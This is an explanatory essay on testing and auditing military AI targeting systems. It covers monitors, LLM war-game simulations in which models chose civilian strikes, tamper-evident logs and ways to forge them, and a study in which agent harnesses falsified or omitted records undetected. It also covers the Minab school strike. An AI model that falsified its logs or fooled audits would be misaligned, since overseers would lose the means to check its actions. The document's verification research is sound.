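Engineers have several replies, the simplest of which is to use a system only where they have tested it. An army could approve software for steel-hulled warships in open water and forbid its use near ports. Officials pointed out to Manson that a missed shot at sea hits water instead of the civilians it would hit in a city. Luke Cropsey, the general then in charge of the Air Force's battle network, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that narrow uses also make results easier to check, because operators still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like.

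Limits of this kind are an advantage over soldiers, since an army can forbid a program to operate in snow but can't forbid its infantry to be tired. The limits work best for conditions that someone can check before launch. A drone's crew can see whether it's snowing, but they can't tell whether the enemy has changed its camouflage, because they wouldn't notice good camouflage. Narrow limits also make a weapon less useful, and a commander who is losing a battle in the snow will want to lift them.

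A second reply is to add a monitor, a program that compares each new input with the training data and raises a warning if it looks unfamiliar. Suppose a system processes 10,000 scenes, of which 500 are unfamiliar. It errs on 1% of familiar scenes and 75% of unfamiliar ones, as in the Air Force trial, so without a monitor it makes 470 errors. A monitor that catches 80% of the unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones raises 875 warnings, more than half of them false. The system makes about 165 errors on the scenes that are not flagged. The monitor is well worth having because it removes nearly two thirds of the errors, but it still misses 100 unfamiliar scenes.

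Somebody must then deal with the 875 warnings. A jammed drone can't ask anyone for help, so it would have to hold its fire. The enemy could exploit this by making everything look strange, and the army might switch the monitor off after a week of drones not attacking. The monitor would also fail to flag the farmers in the pickup truck, because their picture is familiar.

In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025), from the sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the Fraunhofer research institute, sketch how a warning might help a person. In their example, software on a submarine examines a boat through the periscope and can't classify it as military or civilian. It prompts the user for help and shows a heat map of the parts of the picture that influenced its assessment. The map shows that a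 harpoon raised the software's confidence that the boat was military, and the user can see that it is a fishing boat. This is only an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such maps help. It also depends on the software being unsure, which Simpson's program was not.

The response with the best record is to retest and retrain the software in the theatre of war. This improved Maven in a week in 2017 and revived it in Ukraine. But to score the software, someone has to know what the objects were, and in enemy territory that may take a second sensor or a visit after the battle. Labelling was a problem even in peacetime. Maven's early volunteers were inconsistent, and some were so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. Manson reports that one government contract for labelling is now worth $700 million.

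Retraining also takes time. American forces struck 1,000 or more targets on the first day in Iran, and if the software had encountered something unfamiliar that day, retraining would have come too late for those strikes. An army that wants evidence from the theatre before it relies on a system has to start slowly, which gives up the fast start that is the main attraction of these systems.

### Language models as planners

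Armies now also use language models, which make this problem harder because the range of possible inputs is so wide. People cited by CSIS say these models can help analysts using the Maven Smart System interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. In a US Air Force exercise in 2025, staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, which relays a Breaking Defense report.

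In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute used simulated wars to test whether models' plans were lawful, rather than whether they would work. In each simulation, one model played the governments of six fictional countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each government chose three actions from a list of 30 and wrote down its reasons. Another prompt then summarised the results and began the next turn. Half of the actions were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Dual-use targets, such as railway stations and power plants, serve both soldiers and civilians.

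Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 through 30 simulations each, 90 in all. A third of them were set in the South China Sea, a third in Eastern Europe and a third in the Middle East. There were four metrics:

- The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation.
- The dual-use target rate is the same average for dual-use targets.
- The mean simulated non-combatant casualty value is the average number of civilian deaths assigned to each civilian or dual-use strike.
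- The maximum value takes the deadliest such strike in each simulation and averages these across simulations.

The number of deaths assigned to each type of target was the average from three real attacks on that type. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, on a railway station as 30, on a refugee camp as 86 and on a hospital as 210.

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about 33% | 16.7% |
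| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean deaths assigned per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean deaths assigned per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

LLaMA's civilian target rate was clearly higher than Gemini's, while the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance. The dual-use rates did not differ significantly. LLaMA was significantly higher than GPT-4o on both measures of deaths. The region made little difference. All three models' strikes became more harmful as the war went on, so a test that stopped after four turns would have made each model look safer.

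The share of simulations with a civilian strike sounds alarming partly because each simulation contains so many decisions. Six governments taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, and LLaMA's civilian strikes, which averaged 3.47 per simulation, are about 1.4% of them. If each strike had occurred independently, only about 3% of LLaMA's simulations would have had none, but a third had none. The strikes were therefore concentrated in some simulations, which a buyer could not tell from an average rate. This pattern fits the worry that an early mistake by an AI agent affects everything after it.

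The experiment has serious limits, and Drinkall states most of them. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. The simulations left out random events and uncertain information, and Drinkall did not test how far different prompts would have changed the results. The death counts are so rough that they are useful only for comparing models. The three models were general-purpose rather than adapted for military use, and all are now well behind the best available. The experiment also had no human comparison group. Officers who played the same game with the same list might have bombed more refugee camps or none, so the results can't show that the models comply worse than people.

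The test results do show that a ministry can't treat models as interchangeable. LLaMA and Gemini were given the same crises and options, and one hit civilian targets nearly four times as often as the other.

Drinkall describes another approach, in which Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models plainly unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. The right answer in such a test is clear, but real unlawful orders are seldom so obvious, and a model that refuses to bomb a hospital may still propose a long series of legally doubtful strikes on railway stations. A model that refuses in testing may also no longer refuse once it is in service. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) treats refusals of legitimate military questions as a fault and argues for military models that never refuse, so tests of a public model may reveal little about the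 version an army uses.

Newer tests include *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a safety benchmark designed around military rather than civilian uses, and *WARBENCH* (2026), which tests leading commercial models in extreme military scenarios to find blind spots about international law. *WARBENCH* uses a "completely desensitized environment", which is sensible for research but very different from a command post.

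### If the stated purpose changes the work

With an image classifier, testers mainly need to check that the pictures in the test resemble those in the war. A language model's instructions may also indicate what the task is for, and this could change how well it works. Suppose a model that checks target lists for protected sites, such as hospitals, misses 10% of them when its instructions describe an audit and 16% when they describe a live strike, with nothing in its answers to reveal the difference.

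The system could also be more careful in a live strike than in an audit. A difference in either direction would mean that the audit did not measure how the system behaves in battle, however many cases it contained.

Testers can look for such a gap by giving the model identical cases with different stated purposes. They would need roughly 490 independent cases for each purpose to detect a difference between 10% and 16%. This check is nearly impossible with soldiers, who can tell an exercise from a battle. A model has only its inputs to distinguish the two, so testers could in principle copy those inputs from a real operation. They would have to copy everything, because even a file name containing the word "test" might invalidate the comparison.

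## What machine records can and cannot prove

No test can reproduce every condition of a war, so determining how a system behaved in a real attack requires a record of that attack. Arkin expected robots to supply such evidence. How useful the evidence is depends on what the engineers chose to save, who keeps the file, and whether anyone can compare it with a second source.

### What to write down

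Suppose a decision support system labels a vehicle an ammunition truck, an officer approves the attack, and the vehicle turns out to have been an ambulance. An investigator would want at least these entries in the log:

| Entry | Example | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Drone video from the ten minutes before the strike | Whether medics or patients were in view |
| Software version and settings | A code that identifies the exact model file | Whether this was the version that passed the tests |
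| Labels and scores | Ammunition truck 0.62, ambulance 0.31 | How close the software came to the right label |
| Limits in force | Minimum score of 0.60, permitted area, date of the no-strike list | Whether the attack broke the army's own orders |
| Alternatives shown | A smaller missile, or a second pass by the drone | Whether the officer had a less harmful option |
| Approval | Name, target, weapon, time the proposal appeared, time of approval | How long the officer had, though not what the officer understood |
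| Weapon | Time of launch and aim point | Whether the missile went where the officer had sent it |

*Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist in the Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI, includes questions about whether developers plan to track model versions together with test results and whether the system's report automatically includes an explanation of its decision. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing groups of AI agents, stores the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. With the seed, the model file and the original inputs, engineers can usually rerun a decision and get the same answer.

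Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that requirements for auditing and explanation should be part of the design from the start. Such requirements are hard to add later. If a drone transmits only a label and a small cropped picture to save bandwidth, nobody can recover the rest of the scene after the drone explodes.

### How a tamper-evident log works

The army that owns a log may have reasons to change it. Engineers can make changes detectable with a hash function, *H*, which turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. In a hash chain, each new hash depends on the one before:

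*hₙ* = *H*(entry *n* joined to *hₙ₋₁*)

For the strike on the ambulance, the chain might grow like this:

1. At 14:02:10 the software labels the vehicle an ammunition truck with a score of 0.62. The log computes *h₁* from this entry.
2. At 14:02:31 the officer approves the attack. The log joins *h₁* to this entry and computes *h₂* from both.
3. At 14:02:50 the missile launches. The log joins *h₂* to this entry and computes *h₃*.

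A week later somebody changes 0.62 to 0.92 to make the mistake look more reasonable. The first entry no longer matches the copy of *h₁* stored with the second, so anyone who checks the chain will notice. The forger can replace *h₁*, but that changes *h₂*, which changes *h₃*.

A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash in moments, and the new chain will pass the check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic engineering, acknowledges this weakness in the system's own log. It also points out that the first part of a valid chain is a valid chain, so an administrator can delete the last entries and the rest will still pass. Regularly sending the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside fixes both problems. If an inspector received *h₃* that evening, the forged log won't match it.

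Who counts as an outside party depends on the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud service protects its customers' logs with hashes, but customers have to trust Amazon, which doesn't work if Amazon is a party to the dispute. An army accused of a war crime is also a party to the dispute, so its headquarters is a poor place to keep the only copy of the hashes.

A separate problem is that an enemy could capture a drone and rewrite its records. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) addresses this by having the logging machine authenticate each entry with a secret key, then derive the next key by a calculation that nobody can reverse. If the machine also erases the old key, the enemy gets only the current one and can't change earlier entries without detection. Kelsey later cautioned, in a message that Travis H. quoted on a mailing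 list (*Interesting bit of a quote*, 2006), that the method works only if the machine does not falsify the log when writing it.

### False entries and missing ones

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when a machine falsifies its own log. They studied AI agents that write computer code. The software that runs such an agent, called a harness, also records what the agent did. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and then made the harness falsify its records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

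Records can also be incomplete when nobody is trying to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the widely used harness SWE-agent, run as released, left out tool calls the model had made, yet its records looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Careful reading doesn't reliably show whether a record has been altered. When the researchers made one small change in each of 115 records, a panel of people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another caught 85% of the altered records but also flagged 42% of the clean ones. The Pentagon centre developing an AI assistant for civilian harm assessments would have to account for this, because reading records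 faster doesn't recover information they leave out.

The researchers also kept a separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model, and comparing it with the harness's own record worked much better. In one set of runs, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were programming tasks, and military systems may keep better records than coding tools do, but in both settings a hash chain protects only the entries that were written, so finding omitted ones requires another source.

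Armies already have some sources suitable for checking a machine's log. If an aircraft takes off with four missiles and lands with one, but its targeting log contains only two launches, a launch is missing from the log, even if its hashes match. The count is most useful if the people who load the missiles don't answer to the people who run the targeting system.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows that refuting a claim about an AI agent takes much less evidence than supporting one. Suppose an army says that an officer approved every strike in March. One confirmed strike with no approval in a complete approvals register contradicts the claim. To support it, the army must show that it recorded every strike and match each one to an approval for that target and weapon. If the register for one afternoon is lost and the log for those hours names no approvals, the right verdict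 in Zhao's scheme is "undecidable", because an officer may still have approved those strikes.

Comparing records doesn't help with false inputs. If an enemy parks a plywood tank beside a farmhouse, every record will show a tank. The log is still useful, since the legal test is what attackers had reason to believe, and the picture shows how convincing the decoy was.

### Sealed records that inspectors can't read

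Even a perfect log proves nothing to outsiders if its owner keeps it secret, and armies have good reasons to hide what their sensors can see. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to address this problem for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. They envisioned a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but permit remotely controlled ones. A software update could switch an armed drone from one to the other, and they considered it virtually impossible to verify that a drone has no hidden autonomous mode. They therefore wanted each state to be able to prove afterwards that a person had controlled a particular attack.

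Under their proposal, the operator's console would save the video and other data shown to the operator, a separate video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It would also save codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. These codes might be stored in physical keys, and the weapon wouldn't work without the keys. The state would keep the last stretch of this data, up to and including the command to attack, as the official record.

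A device called a "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the command. The console also sends this hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fires. Inspectors visit periodically to check the boxes and copy the hashes and times. A thief who stole the inspectors' database would learn little, because the hashes are meaningless without the underlying records.

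Suppose that a drone later kills people at a wedding and a neighbouring country alleges that it chose the target by itself. The inspectors ask for the record of that attack, compute its hash and compare it with the one they already hold. If the two match, the state hasn't altered the record since the attack. The record must also show that the command came before the shot, because a shot with no earlier command in the weapon's box would be strong evidence that the weapon fired without one. The state can also use the record to refute a false accusation.

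Gubrud and Altmann say that the state could reveal selected details of the record, but a single hash covers the whole file, so blurring one corner of the video would break the match. An older technique, arranging hashes in a tree, would solve this. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a similar system for AI agents, credits Crosby and Wallach with an efficient version. The state could cut its record into 1,024 clips, hash each clip, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remained. To prove that a clip belonged to the record, it would need to show only that clip and ten hashes. But the state would choose which clips to show, so it could withhold any that showed the children.

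The state can also use a drone that it never registered, or refuse to produce the record. If it refuses, the inspectors at least know that an attack took place and that somebody is withholding the record. The proposal, which its designers call a "conceptual sketch", is meant to show that a person gave the command, but a person can command an unlawful attack.

### What the network computed and why

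In principle, a log can hold every number that a neural network computes. A network that labels pictures multiplies the brightness of each pixel by stored values called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. An auditor can redo the arithmetic and confirm that the network correctly computed a score of 0.62 for "truck" from a picture of an ambulance. But the numbers have no descriptions attached, such as "canvas cover" or "mud over the red cross", so the auditor may still not know why the network labelled the ambulance a truck.

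Explanation methods are meant to fill this gap. In a simple one, an analyst covers part of the picture with a grey patch and runs the network again. If the score for "ammunition truck" stays near 0.62 when the patch covers the wheels but drops to 0.20 when it covers a canvas sheet on the roof, the label depended on the canvas. Repeating this across the picture produces a heat map, like the one in the submarine example that showed that a harpoon on a fishing boat had influenced the network.

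Such maps can mislead. If either the canvas or the vehicle's green paint is enough to produce the label, covering one at a time barely changes the score, so neither appears to matter on the map. Testing every combination of covered regions could reveal this, but with 20 regions it would take more than a million runs. The grey patch also makes the picture unlike anything in the training data, so the patch itself might lower the score.

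Heat maps are therefore more useful as leads than as proof. If a map highlights the canvas, engineers can test the software on pictures of ambulances with and without canvas sheets and compare the error rates. This is an advantage of machines, since nobody can put a soldier back at the same checkpoint with the same memories and change only the colour of the car.

The reasons a language model gives in words are another output of the network and may not describe the calculation that led to its recommendation, even though they look like what an investigator wants. Dai and colleagues therefore class an agent's own account as uncorroborated. The AI models that read their records overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that something else corroborated.

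Assaad and Dorsey conclude that models nobody can question about their reasoning are ill-suited to military decisions. Soldiers' explanations can also be unreliable, as when men on the *Vincennes* reported that a climbing airliner was descending, but investigators can cross-examine soldiers and compare their stories. For a machine, the most important legal question is often whether the people who used it knew or should have known about a flaw, such as confusing ambulances with trucks, rather than why the network produced its output. Test reports and earlier complaints may answer that question better than a heat map of what influenced the network.

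### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

In late January 2024 a drone attack on an American base in Jordan killed three soldiers. On the night of 2 February the United States retaliated against Iranian forces and allied militias at seven sites in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, American aircraft dropped more than 125 precision weapons on more than 85 targets in about half an hour.

One of the places they hit was al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, heard the noise and stepped out of his home. A missile destroyed a parked car beside him and killed him. His brother Anmar, a nurse, identified the remains, which took the family two days to gather.

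Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes on 2 February, as The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024) reported. The algorithms belonged to Project Maven. Moore told Bloomberg (2024) that Maven helped find potential targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked every step involving AI.

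The American military took most of a year to acknowledge any civilian deaths. In a report of 31 December 2024, it accepted that the night's strikes had killed two civilians, but Airwars notes that it didn't say in which country. A two-line letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family followed in January 2025, which named him but didn't mention the circumstances of his death. His brother says the family received no compensation from the United States. One local source had listed al-Rawi among a militia brigade's dead, but most described him as a civilian, and the military accepted that he was.

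In 2026 journalists from Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. Central Command also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the estimate of civilian harm.

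Jessica Dorsey, who co-wrote *Designing Lawful Military AI*, told The Independent (*AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, 2026) that the second answer implies that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence behind a strike. That is the most natural reading, but the records may exist without anything linking them to this strike, or the spokesperson may not have had access to them. An American official also said that a few targets appeared only after the mission had begun, and the car may have been one of them.

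Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and that is itself a failure of verification. The first answer gives little reassurance, because finding "no indication" of AI is meaningful only if the investigators had records that would have shown its use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and says none has yet examined the technology used to select the target.

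The missing information would have been technically simple to record. A reference number copied from Maven's detection into each target's file would have been enough to show whether the software had proposed the target. In 2025 the director of the agency that runs Maven's image recognition said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence produced with AI. Such a label could show in future whether the software proposed a target, if it stays attached to the intelligence all the way to the strike file.

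### Cameras, radios and witnesses

Human forces can keep many of the same records. Aircraft and some soldiers carry cameras, and commands can store time-stamped radio traffic. In 2011 a British marine, Alexander Blackman, shot a wounded Afghan prisoner. Another marine's helmet camera recorded it, and without that recording there would probably have been no trial. A court martial convicted Blackman of murder in 2013, though an appeal court later reduced the conviction to manslaughter.

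People can stage scenes for cameras, just as they can feed false data to logs. The Australian special forces who placed weapons beside bodies produced genuine photographs of a staged scene. A soldier can also switch off a helmet camera or look at something outside its view.

Some of the strongest visual evidence of recent war crimes comes from drones that people flew by remote control. From July 2024, Russian drone operators attacked civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, dropping explosives on people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus. Russian Telegram channels published hundreds of videos from the drones' cameras, often with music and threats. The United Nations' Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine examined more than 300 videos for its report *They are hunting us* (2025) and established where 124 of them were filmed. It also interviewed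 91 people and collected medical reports and death certificates.

The investigators could sometimes match a video of an attack to the victim. A 33-year-old man told them that in January 2025 he hid under a tree from a drone. It stopped above him, and he jumped aside just before it dropped an explosive that badly injured his leg. A Telegram channel had posted the drone's video of the attack, so the investigators had independent accounts from the victim and the attackers' side.

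The footage also helped prove intent. The operators had watched live video of people who were visibly civilians and attacked them anyway. The commission concluded that they had committed war crimes and the crime against humanity of murder. For a later report, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) examined more than 500 videos and interviewed 226 people. It identified individual operators, their units and their commanders.

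An autonomous drone with the same camera could have recorded the same pictures, but they would have proved less about any person's intentions, because perhaps nobody was watching. Investigators would have had to find out who launched it, what that person knew about its errors and what targets it had been set to attack.

Because the perpetrators chose which Kherson videos to publish, the videos can't show how often drone operators held their fire or how many attacks nobody posted. The Russian authorities didn't answer 35 written requests from the commission. They may well have had more evidence, since a Russian general said in July 2025 that a new control system let his forces track their drone use, according to the United Nations text of the later report. The commission also couldn't settle Russian allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks, because it had no access to the territory and Russia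 didn't answer its questions.

| | Soldier with a camera | Person flying a drone | Targeting software with a full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can investigators see the scene? | Partly, if the camera was on | Yes, if someone saved the video | Yes, if someone saved the sensor data |
| Can they ask for reasons? | Yes, but the answer may be false | Yes, but the answer may be false | Only through explanation methods |
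| Can they repeat the decision? | No | No | Yes, with the same software and inputs |
| Can the decision-maker come forward as a witness? | Yes | Yes | No |

Much of the machine's advantage therefore comes from recording. In the first section's example, investigators detected 5% of soldiers' violations and 80% of a fully logged machine's. If cameras and stored radio traffic raised the soldiers' figure to 50%, that would close 45 percentage points of the 75-point gap. The real proportion is unknown, but an army could measure it by giving some units cameras and comparing how many violations investigators detect in units with and without them.

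Replacing soldiers with software also removes witnesses. The Australian inquiry began after a sociologist heard accounts of killings that the official reports had hidden. A log can contain more detail than any of those accounts, but an investigator sees it only if someone with access hands it over.

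## Finding out who was killed after an AI-assisted attack

A complete log can show that software labelled a house a command post, that an officer approved the attack, and that the bomb fell where the officer aimed it, but not who was in the house. To find that out, somebody has to examine the site afterward, from the air or on the ground.

### What a damage assessment is for

American forces examine their strikes through battle damage assessment, which has three stages, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (CNN, July 2026). The first two answer basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

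The early stages start from the target file. If the file describes a school as a naval building, a missile that flattens the school has hit its intended target. Overhead images can show a collapsed roof but seldom who is under it.

Investigators on the ground can collect names and ages from relatives, hospitals and graves. They can ask neighbours what the building that was hit was used for, and match metal fragments to a type of missile. But a dead fighter's family may describe him as a civilian, and whoever controls the area decides which witnesses can speak.

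The dispute over the 2019 Barisha attack, on three men in a vehicle that Maven had detected, depends on this kind of evidence. According to Shabibi, the Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated the survivor's rejected claim, but it never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, so outside investigators had no reason to ask about the software before then.

### The errors nobody finds

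Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks on targets that software proposed, and 50 of them hit civilians by mistake. If the army learns of only five of these mistakes, from relatives and reporters, it will record the other 45 as successes and calculate an error rate of 0.5% instead of 5%.

Retraining the software on those files can make it worse. Suppose it mistook a farmhouse with a tall aerial for a command post. A bomb destroyed the farmhouse and nobody complained, so the farmhouse goes into the training data as a confirmed command post. The next version may be more confident that farmhouses with aerials are command posts, and it will also score better on any test that engineers build from the same files.

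The gaps in real records are large. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions there have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while the American military has confirmed five deaths. In one late admission, Africa Command, which runs American operations on most of the continent, acknowledged civilian deaths from an April 2018 air strike at El Burr after denying them for a year, according to Airwars.

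The share of deaths that officials acknowledge also varies between battles. Airwars found that the United States had acknowledged 3% of the lowest estimate of civilian harm in the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, compared with more than a third in the battle of Mosul in Iraq.

An army could correct for this by investigating a random sample of its strikes, including those that nobody has complained about. Suppose it has confirmed civilian deaths in 20 of 1,000 strikes. It picks 100 of the other 980 at random and finds that civilians died in eight of them. It can then estimate that about 78 of the 980 killed civilians, which brings the total to about 98 strikes. In enemy territory, investigators may have to rely on telephone interviews, photographs and burial records. They will miss some deaths, but they can still find others that nobody reported.

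Public information from Somalia is getting scarcer. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. DeCamp (2026) reported in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that the command had announced at least 104 air strikes there in 2026 as of 1 December.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, heard that bombs were falling on Tehran. They decided to send the children home and began phoning parents. Many parents had not arrived when the first missile hit, at about 11.20 according to witnesses cited by Airwars (2026). The principal had moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, which a later missile also hit. Survivors described two missiles, while Iranian officials described three.

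The missiles were almost certainly American. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school that day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided weapons had hit the site, which makes a stray missile unlikely. By 11 March, officials had told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in June he said, "I don't think it was us".

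Counting the dead took much longer. Within hours, Iranian media reported 40 deaths, then about 150 the next day and later 168. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first. In April, after DNA tests, the local prosecutor lowered the toll to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. The higher figure remained a symbol, and Iran's footballers wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup.

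Investigators outside Iran could not easily go there to check who had been killed. The government had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, and families feared punishment for talking (Associated Press, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). The shutdown also prevented Amnesty International (2026) from speaking directly to witnesses or victims' families.

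Airwars spent months comparing the prosecutor's list with news interviews, funeral videos and social media posts. It reconstructed family trees to link siblings and parents, and it counted a person on the official list only if it found an independent source. It named 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Searchers found only a sweater and a shoe belonging to Makan Nasiri, a seven-year-old.

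This was one of the most closely studied attacks of the war. It hit a school, which had class lists, and grieving parents gave interviews. An attack that kills two labourers on a road will rarely get close to that much scrutiny, so the evidence of who was killed in most strikes is likely to be much poorer.

### Seven years of missed corrections

Between 2013 and 2016, the school was walled off from the Revolutionary Guard's naval base, the watchtowers were taken down, and three public entrances were opened. The school later gained a sports field and blue and pink walls. It had a website with photographs of its pupils.

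At least one American analyst noticed the change and in 2019 recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, and the satellite imagery they used for the strike was seven years old.

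Later checks failed as well. Cohen's sources said that databases carried warnings that information about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". American doctrine also includes an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, called vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that cuts there had stopped work on updating the lists of protected sites.

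Analysts, targeting officers, lawyers and a commander were all supposed to check an attack, but if they all start from the same database entry, one mistake in it can mislead them all. Orenstein (2026), a retired US Army lawyer writing for Just Security, notes that a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have found the error. A new satellite image or a public map might have, because its accuracy did not depend on the database.

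After the strike, some targeting experts hoped that software could provide such a check, for example by comparing target lists with Google Maps and sending any conflicts to a person. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative using AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a step toward this. The idea is sensible, but matching coordinates against a map needs little AI, and an AI model using the same seven-year-old picture would make the same mistake. Testers could measure how well the system works by adding 100 former military buildings that are now schools, clinics or shops to a practice target list and counting how many it flags.

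Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, put the responsibility on people. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### What Maven contributed

The Maven Smart System helped choose both targets and weapons in the Iran campaign, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Its role in this strike is harder to establish. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

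Early accounts mostly cleared the software. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame and that officials thought it unlikely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error.

In September, Bloomberg reported on the unreleased Pentagon investigation, citing officials familiar with its findings. According to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the officials described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus,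 the former commander in Iraq, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

These accounts are more compatible than their headlines make them seem. Maven could have recommended the site because the DIA's records listed it as a naval facility, and a person could then have approved the recommendation.

| Statement | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Video, missile fragments and officials' accounts agree |
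| The target record was years out of date | Satellite imagery and officials' accounts agree |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg reported it, but the Pentagon has not released the investigation |
| AI created the wrong label | Unlikely, because the label dates from when the building belonged to the base |
| The attack would not have happened without AI | Disputed |

The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is also uncertain. The Decoder reported that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest. Neither report establishes what Claude did, if anything, in relation to the school.

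The main dispute is therefore about the last row of the table. People have made this mistake without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. But speed may have made the mistake in Minab more likely. Spending half an hour checking each of 1,000 targets against recent imagery would have taken 500 hours of work. Planners without Maven might have chosen fewer targets and looked at each for longer. However, the base was a fixed site, and analysts could have checked it at any time in the previous ten years.

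Orenstein suggests that a system like Maven may have "laundered" the old label, making it look like fresh analysis. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify failures it did not create. Both ideas are plausible, and Maven's records could help test them. An investigator would want to know where the recommendation came from, how long the approving officer looked at it, and whether the screen showed the age of the data.

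### An assessment that nobody ordered

The military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, and the results indicated that American forces had hit the school. As of early July, nobody had asked the DIA for the third stage. Cohen's sources said this was unprecedented for such a notable strike.

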